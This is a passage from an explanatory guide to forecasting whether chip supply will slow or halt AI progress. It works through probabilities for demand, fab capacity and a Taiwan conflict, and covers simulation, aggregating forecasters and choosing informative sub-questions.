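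An estimate for chips can contain both mistakes. War is one route on the list, but it is also a short chain of events. The war has to start, stop the fabs for long enough, and leave demand high enough that chip supply is the limit. A forecaster who splits each route into many stages and lists many routes has no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

Dependence also pushes chains and lists in opposite directions. For any two events,

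P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If each has a probability of 30 percent, the results are:

| How the events are related | Chance of the second if the first happens | Both happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cannot happen together | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Independent | 30% | 9% | 51% |
| Closely linked | 70% | 21% | 39% |
| They always happen together | 100% | 30% | 30% |

When events tend to happen together, multiplying their separate probabilities underestimates the chance that both happen, and adding them overestimates the chance that at least one does. The wafer and power estimates were an example of the first error. For chip-limited slowdowns, the most important common cause is demand. If developers cannot pay for more chips, neither a lack of EUV machines nor a war produces a chip-limited slowdown.

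Suppose strong and weak demand are equally likely. If demand is strong, each of two routes has a 30 percent chance of causing a slowdown, and if it is weak, each has a 2 percent chance. Each route then has a 16 percent chance overall, and adding them gives 32 percent. But the chance of avoiding both is 0.7² = 49 percent with strong demand and 0.98² = 96 percent with weak demand, so the true total is

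1 − (0.49 + 0.96) / 2 ≈ 27.5%

A forecaster is therefore safer dividing the question first by whatever affects several routes at once, then estimating each route separately within each case. Splitting further is worthwhile only where there is separate evidence for the new parts. Factory growth and war are worth separating because ASML's production plans are evidence about factory growth and China's military preparations are evidence about war. Splitting a war over Taiwan into ten ways it could begin is not worthwhile unless they would affect chip production differently.

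## A worked estimate from start to finish

Estimating how likely chip supply is to slow AI development takes four probabilities, and estimating how likely it is to halt development takes two more. All six are illustrative judgments based on the evidence about factories, money and Taiwan. Anyone who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic by hand.

A shortage has probably been under way since January 2026, and if it ends just short of the required twelve months, there is a good chance that a later one will qualify. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC was still short of 3-nanometer, 2-nanometer and packaging capacity in September. The research firm TrendForce expects HBM to cost $3.70 per gigabit in 2027, up from $1.67 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be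 so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, doubts that memory supply will match demand before late 2028. Memory sellers gain from such warnings, but a probability of about 98 percent for a shortage still seems reasonable.

### Four inputs for a slowdown

A slowdown could happen because chip production gradually falls behind what buyers would pay for, or because Taiwan's fabs stop.

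| Input | Probability |
|---|---|
| Buyers can pay for fast growth in compute | 50% |
| Chip production falls behind, if buyers can pay | 50% |
| Taiwan's fabs stop for at least a year, starting by the end of 2043 | 35% |
| Three slow years follow, if the fabs stop | 60% |

**Buyers can pay.** After AI companies have used up the capacity that other buyers can spare, they would have to be willing to fund growth of at least 1.73-fold a year for three years or more. Compute per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, so spending would have to grow by

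1.73 / 1.3 ≈ 1.33

or 33 percent a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $4.2 trillion in 2032, roughly 3 or 4 percent of world output. That is a great deal of money, and the cloud companies' cash flow has been growing by only 23 percent a year. On the other hand, AI developers' revenue has been growing two- to threefold. Demand for tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, also appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*. Even odds seem fair.

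**Chip production falls behind.** At the rates TSMC has achieved, and even at the faster rates Coleman expects with advanced AI, new compute would grow only 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year over the long run. That alone would justify a probability above 50 percent. But ASML is expanding faster than forecasters assumed, AI may help build factories sooner than Coleman thinks, and electricity could become the limit before chips do.

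**Taiwan's fabs stop.** The yearly invasion rates suggested earlier add up to 0.41 by the end of 2043, and an invasion has an 85 percent chance of stopping the fabs for a year. A long blockade has a rate of 1 percent a year and a 40 percent chance of doing so. A sufficiently destructive earthquake has a rate of 0.1 percent a year. Over 17 years, these come to

0.41 × 0.85 + 0.17 × 0.40 + 0.017 ≈ 0.43

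1 − exp(−0.43) ≈ 35%

**Three slow years follow a war.** The earlier estimates of this probability were 90 percent for a war in 2028 and 60 percent for one in 2040. Weighted by how likely a war is at each date, they average about 73 percent. Both assumed that compute would otherwise have been growing quickly. If money were already tight, a war would leave fewer orders unfilled, and 47 percent seems more reasonable. With even odds that buyers can pay, the average of 73 and 47 percent is 60 percent.

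The rest is multiplication:

production falls behind: 0.50 × 0.50 = 25%

Taiwan's fabs stop and three slow years follow: 0.35 × 0.60 = 21%

at least one of them: 1 − 0.75 × 0.79 ≈ 41%

The last line assumes that the two causes are independent.

The risk of losing Taiwan's chip production accounts for most of the difference between this result and a hunch of 20 percent. Without that risk, the estimate would be 25 percent. A forecaster who based the hunch on past shortages would have had no reason to include it, since none of the earlier comparisons involved the loss of the world's main producer.

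The threshold of 1.73 also needs checking, because it assumed that the stock of AI compute would triple every year from 2022 to 2026. Epoch AI estimates growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that held for three years, and the stock then grows from 20 million to 53 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2.65-fold, the average is

(3.3<sup>3</sup> × 2.65)<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 3.12

The threshold would rise to 1.77, and wafer output would have to grow by 25 percent a year instead of 23 to stay above it. That makes a slowdown slightly more likely, but the change is smaller than the uncertainty in any of the four inputs.

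For a halt, a reasonable estimate is that 3 percent of slowdowns caused by lagging production would turn into one. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to hit a wall if growth in compute slows, since even flat spending would keep adding chips for years. The earlier figures for a war were 10 percent in 2028 and 3 percent in 2040, so 6 percent is a fair average:

0.25 × 3% + 0.21 × 6% ≈ 2%

### Which input matters most

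To find out which input matters most, a forecaster can change one at a time and leave the others alone.

| Input | Low and high values | Probability of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers can pay | 30–70% | 33–49% |
| Chip production falls behind | 25–75% | 31–51% |
| Taiwan's fabs stop | 17–55% | 33–50% |
| Three slow years follow | 40–80% | 36–46% |

The low value for Taiwan comes from the historical invasion rate of 1.3 percent a year, and the high value from Metaculus's forecast, which implies about 5.5 percent a year. The other ranges are judgments. The probability that production falls behind belongs near the bottom of its range if Binder is right about how fast an automated economy could build factories, and near the top if Europe 2031's forecast is right.

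Production matters most in the table because its range is the widest. But raising the probability that Taiwan's fabs stop by 1 percentage point adds 0.45 points to the total, compared with 0.40 for production. Research on production is still probably the better use of a forecaster's time, because forecasters can read ASML's published plans but have no such access to the Chinese leadership's.

The probability of a slowdown is 14 percent with all four inputs at their low values and 73 percent with all four at their high values. These extremes are less likely than the result in any single row, because all four judgments would have to be wrong in the same direction.

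The probability of a halt depends more on the last step, the share of slowdowns that become halts. If 15 percent of slowdowns that follow a war became halts instead of 6 percent, the total would rise from 2 to about 4 percent. It would also rise to about 4 percent if 10 percent of slowdowns caused by lagging production became halts.

### When inputs move together

Changing one input at a time can mislead, because a change in demand would also change supply. The more money AI companies have, the more factories they can pay for, as memory buyers have already offered to do at SK Hynix.

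Stronger demand makes a shortage more likely because more orders go unfilled. But it can make a slowdown less likely if it pays for new factories, because a slowdown depends on how fast compute grows.

Suppose a forecaster becomes more confident that buyers can pay and raises that input from 50 to 70 percent. If production stays at 50 percent, the total rises to 49 percent. If the extra money also lowers the chance that production falls behind to 40 percent, the total is

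1 − (1 − 0.70 × 0.40) × 0.79 ≈ 43%

In the opposite case, buyers have a 30 percent chance of being able to pay, and manufacturers build so cautiously that production has a 60 percent chance of falling behind if buyers can pay. The total is 35 percent instead of 33. Allowing for the link reduces the effect of the demand input from 16 percentage points to 8.

Demand also affects how much damage a war would do, so the two causes of a slowdown are not quite independent. The table separates the cases.

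| | Buyers can pay | Buyers cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| Production falls behind | 50% | 0% |
| Taiwan's fabs stop and three slow years follow | 0.35 × 73% ≈ 26% | 0.35 × 47% ≈ 16% |
| At least one | 63% | 16% |

The two cases are equally likely, so the total is about 40 percent, almost the same as before. The table is more useful than the total because it shows that a slowdown is likely if investors keep paying and unlikely if they stop.

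### What a simulation would add

Four fixed probabilities leave out timing. Factories ordered in a boom may open in a slump, and a war in 2029 would do more damage than one in 2041. A Monte Carlo simulation can include timing. It simulates the twenty years thousands of times, with different randomly chosen inputs each time, and counts how many runs contain a slowdown.

Epoch AI's estimates of recent chip production already use this method. *AI Chip Components* runs a simulation with 10,000 random draws and gives a range that contains 90 percent of the results. For the price of a 3-nanometer wafer, it uses a low value of $17,000, a middle value of $20,000 and a high value of $22,000. Epoch AI found that the resulting wafer counts were 4 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's figures in each quarter of 2025. In about 5 percent of the draws for 2025, chip designers used more memory than the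 world produced, which is impossible, so these draws give an idea of how large the errors are.

Epoch AI represents each uncertain input with a triangular distribution, in which values become steadily less likely on either side of a peak. A forecaster could do the same for growth in wafer output, with 8 percent a year as the lowest value (TSMC's record), 18 percent as the most likely (Coleman's forecast with advanced AI) and 41 percent as the highest (doubling every two years). The share of draws above the 23 percent needed to avoid a slowdown is then

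(41 − 23)<sup>2</sup> / ((41 − 8) × (41 − 18)) ≈ 43%

So 57 percent of draws would fall short. If the requirement is 25 percent, 66 percent would.

Epoch AI draws each input independently, which is reasonable for measuring a past year because an error in the wafer price has little to do with an error in how many chips work. Over a twenty-year forecast, however, a boom in AI revenue would raise spending, wafer output and power supply together, so independent draws would produce too few runs in which they all grow quickly or all stall. The simulation should draw AI revenue first and let the other inputs depend on it.

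For each year of a run, the program would then calculate how many chips factories could make, how many buyers could pay for and how many data centers could power, and add the smallest of the three numbers to the stock. It would base new factory capacity on orders from about four years earlier, the delay memory makers had in this boom. It would also draw at random whether a war begins that year.

The table shows three years of one such run, with invented values. The stock of AI compute is 100 at the end of 2030, and no chips wear out.

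| | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories can make | 70 | 100 | 140 |
| Buyers can pay for | 90 | 95 | 180 |
| Data centers can power | 80 | 110 | 150 |
| Added to the stock | 70 | 95 | 140 |
| Binding constraint | Chip production | Money | Chip production |
| Stock at the end of the year | 170 | 265 | 405 |

Compute grows about fourfold in three years, less than the 5.2-fold needed to avoid a slowdown. Chip production is the limiting factor in two of those years, so the run counts as a chip-limited slowdown. If buyers could have paid for only 65 in 2031, the stock would have reached 400 instead of 405. Money would then have been the limiting factor in two of the three years, and the run would not have counted as chip-limited.

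A forecaster therefore has to write down the rule for deciding which constraint caused a slowdown before running the program. The forecaster should also rerun every slowdown with unlimited chips. In this example, money and power would then have limited the additions to 80, 95 and 150, for a stock of 425. Growth would still have been too slow, so chips made little difference even though they were the binding constraint for most of the period. A forecaster can use the simulation to count how often chips are binding and how often more of them would have prevented the slowdown. The second number would be lower, and more useful to an investor deciding whether to pay for a fab.

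Running the program more times reduces random error in the result, but doesn't correct for unrealistic assumptions. If the model implies a probability of 40 percent, chance alone would rarely move the result of 10,000 runs by more than 1 percentage point, while an unrealistic range for wafer growth could move it by 20 points.

### Why one bottleneck is not enough

A teaching calculator from Stanford shows what can go wrong when a model uses only the slowest-growing input. The user sets yearly growth rates for five factors, which default to 45 percent for chip production, 28 percent for memory bandwidth, 15 percent for energy, 35 percent for networks and 310 percent for demand. The calculator takes the lowest supply rate, energy's 15 percent, and subtracts the growth in demand to get a gap of −295 percentage points.

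The main problem is that it compares growth rates instead of amounts. Suppose there is enough power for 200 chips, growing 15 percent a year, and factories make 100 chips, growing 45 percent. Power grows more slowly, but chips are the binding constraint until they catch up after

ln 2 / ln(1.45 / 1.15) ≈ 3 years

Some of the factors should be multiplied together. The memory figure measures how much faster memory becomes from one generation of chips to the next. If bandwidth per chip grows 28 percent and the number of chips grows 45 percent, total bandwidth grows 86 percent, whereas taking the minimum would give 28 percent.

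The defaults do not fit recent history either. They imply that usable compute grows 15 percent a year, but the stock tripled in 2025. The calculator cites Epoch AI's sales data for its 45 percent growth in chip production, but Epoch AI measured 2.5-fold yearly growth, which is 150 percent. The calculator also defines demand as compute that users consume, which cannot keep growing 310 percent a year if supply grows only 15 percent.

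Two of its suggested experiments do not work as described. The first, raising chip production to 80 percent, is supposed to move the bottleneck to energy, but energy is already the bottleneck at the default settings. The second, cutting demand growth to 100 percent, is supposed to let supply catch up, but the gap is still −85 points.

Stanford calls the calculator a "pedagogical toy" and warns that its factors are not really independent. It still shows how solving one bottleneck exposes the next. A better way to forecast is to estimate how much compute each constraint would allow in a given year and compare those amounts. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* does this for the largest training runs.

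### Combining several forecasters

Before forecasters combine their answers, they should make sure they are answering the same question, for example by agreeing on whether a treaty that caps chip production counts as a limit on chip supply.

The simplest way to combine answers is to average the probabilities. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.25. To combine n forecasts, multiply their odds, take the nth root and convert the result back to a probability. Suppose three forecasters give a slowdown 10, 40 and 60 percent:

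odds = (0.111 × 0.667 × 1.5)<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 0.48

probability = 0.48 / 1.48 ≈ 32%

The ordinary average is 37 percent, so the choice of method makes little difference here. It matters much more for rare events. If the same three people put the probability of a halt at 0.1, 2 and 10 percent, the ordinary average is 4 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.3 percent.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average. In its example, one expert puts an event at 10 percent and another at 1 percent, and the reader doesn't know which to trust. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability is 5.5 percent. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2 percent, which is too low if the 10 percent expert may be right.

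That argument is strongest when the forecasts depend on assumptions that exclude each other, such as that AI will or will not greatly speed up factory building. When the forecasters have each weighed all the possibilities and know different things, the geometric mean makes better use of a confident forecast. However, one careless answer near zero can lower it a lot, so it is worth asking that person for reasons first.

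Some researchers also move the combined forecast further from 50 percent, which they call extremizing. They reason that each person knows only part of the evidence and so stays too close to 50 percent, as does the average. Raising the odds of 0.48 to the power of 1.5 gives 0.33, which lowers the probability from 32 to 25 percent. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity (2015)* shows that extremizing an average slightly is more likely to improve it than to harm it. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts (2015)*, forecasts need a lot of extremizing if they come from widely different sources, but little if they come from a team that works closely together. People who forecast chip supply mostly read the same estimates from Epoch AI, CNAS and a few analysts, so their average should be extremized very little,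 if at all.

Combining forecasters' final answers is better than combining their inputs. Suppose one forecaster gives buyers an 80 percent chance of being able to pay and production a 20 percent chance of falling behind, and another gives 20 and 80 percent. Each multiplies the two numbers and gets 16 percent. Averaging their inputs first would give 50 percent for each input and a product of 25 percent, which is higher than either forecaster's estimate.

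The inputs are still useful for finding out why people disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests putting your own probabilities into someone else's breakdown of a question. If two people assign different probabilities to the same four inputs and get 15 and 50 percent, they can swap one probability at a time and see which swap narrows the gap most.

### Choosing the most informative sub-questions

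Events in the next few years can show whether a forecast for 2046 is on track. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a way to find the most informative ones. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They asked each person to name events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate. A conditional tree links these events to the final question and gives the probability of the outcome with and without each event.

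The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast. From this, McCaslin and colleagues calculated the value of information, which is how much uncertainty about the final question the answer should remove on average. Uncertainty here is the entropy H of a probability p:

H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

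It is 1 at 50 percent and 0 at 0 or 100 percent. For an event with probability q, the share of uncertainty that the answer removes is

1 − (q × H(p if it happens) + (1 − q) × H(p if it does not)) / H(p)

Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. But the sample was small, the forecasters spent no more than a minute on some questions, and the process took a lot of work. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) later opened four of the most informative questions to the public.

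The same calculation works for chips. The table starts from a 41 percent chance of a slowdown, and its other probabilities are illustrative.

| Event | Chance | Slowdown if it happens | Slowdown if not | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire destroys ASML's main factory by the end of 2030 | 0.5% | 95% | 41% | 0.5% |
| ASML delivers at least 110 EUV machines in 2028 | 52% | 34% | 48% | 1.5% |
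| Taiwan's fabs stop for a year, starting by the end of 2030 | 10% | 88% | 36% | 7.9% |
| New compute grows less than 1.5-fold in 2030 while chipmakers refuse orders | 25% | 70% | 31% | 8.5% |

A fire at ASML would change the forecast greatly, but it is so unlikely that asking about it removes almost no uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues noticed that their interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events like this. The question about 2030 is the most informative in the table because the event is fairly likely and would show production was falling behind. The question about ASML's deliveries is much less informative, but its answer comes two years earlier.

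Bayes' rule gives the size of the updates in the ASML row. Suppose ASML has a 70 percent chance of reaching 110 machines if chip production will keep up in the long run, and a 35 percent chance if it won't. Reaching 110 would then lower the probability that production falls behind from 50 to 33 percent, and the total from 41 to 34 percent. Falling short would raise the probability that production falls behind to 68 percent and the total to 48 percent.

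### What to check each year

The most direct indicator is growth in newly sold compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists regularly updated databases of chip sales and imports. In October, Epoch AI found some signs that growth had slowed further since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between products, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its Rubin chips by the end of July. One weak quarter should therefore hardly change the estimate, but two years of growth below 1.7-fold should change it a lot, provided chipmakers are still refusing orders.

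Growth in H100-equivalents can understate what developers gain from newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. A slowdown in the growth of H100-equivalents would still meet the definition, but it would matter less to AI developers if agent capacity kept growing faster than computing power.

| What to check | Raise the estimate if | Lower the estimate if |
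|---|---|---|
| Growth in new compute | It stays below 1.7-fold and chipmakers refuse orders | It stays above twofold |
| ASML's deliveries of EUV machines | They fall behind its plans | They reach 110 in 2028 and keep rising |
| AI capital spending | It grows more than 33% a year without new factories to match | It stops growing and orders fall |
| Finished chips | They go into service at once | They wait for power or buyers |
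| The military balance around Taiwan | China fills its command posts and practices joint landings | Fabs elsewhere take over more of Taiwan's output |

Spending needs the most care. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks the share of cash flow that the cloud companies spend on AI. If they cut back, the estimate should fall at first, because fewer buyers could pay for chips. But after a cut deep enough to stop factory construction too, the estimate should rise again if AI revenue recovers.

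High memory prices should not raise the estimate much. They are good evidence of a shortage, but a shortage is already close to certain, and the revenue from high prices also funds the factories that would prevent a slowdown.

The estimate should also fall slowly as time passes without a disruption. If Taiwan's fabs are still running normally at the end of 2030, the chance that they stop by the end of 2043 drops from 35 to 28 percent. With the other inputs unchanged, the probability of a slowdown falls from 41 to about 38 percent. A forecaster who still gives 41 percent then should be able to say what news kept the estimate from falling.
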